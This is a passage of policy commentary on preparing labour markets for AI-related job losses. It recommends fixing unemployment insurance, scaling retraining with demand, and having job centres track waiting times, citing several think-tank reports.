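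The two sides disagree less about repairs to the existing system. Furman complained that American labour markets do too little to prepare people for jobs and connect them with employers. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that many people who qualify for unemployment benefits never apply, because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prioritises repairing unemployment insurance over new schemes for AI. A simpler application would help people who lose their jobs, now or later, whether or not the forecasts about AI are right.

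Training for particular occupations can go out of date most easily, so it makes sense to start it small and expand it when employers are hiring. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends collecting frequent data on AI use and job changes, and designing assistance that can grow with the damage. Levy Yeyati also recommends measuring how completion rates change as caseloads rise, and how quickly retraining capacity can expand. Job centres could start recording now how long each person waits for a course and then for a job. If those waits lengthened when one large employer closed, the government would know that the system was not ready for several to close at once.
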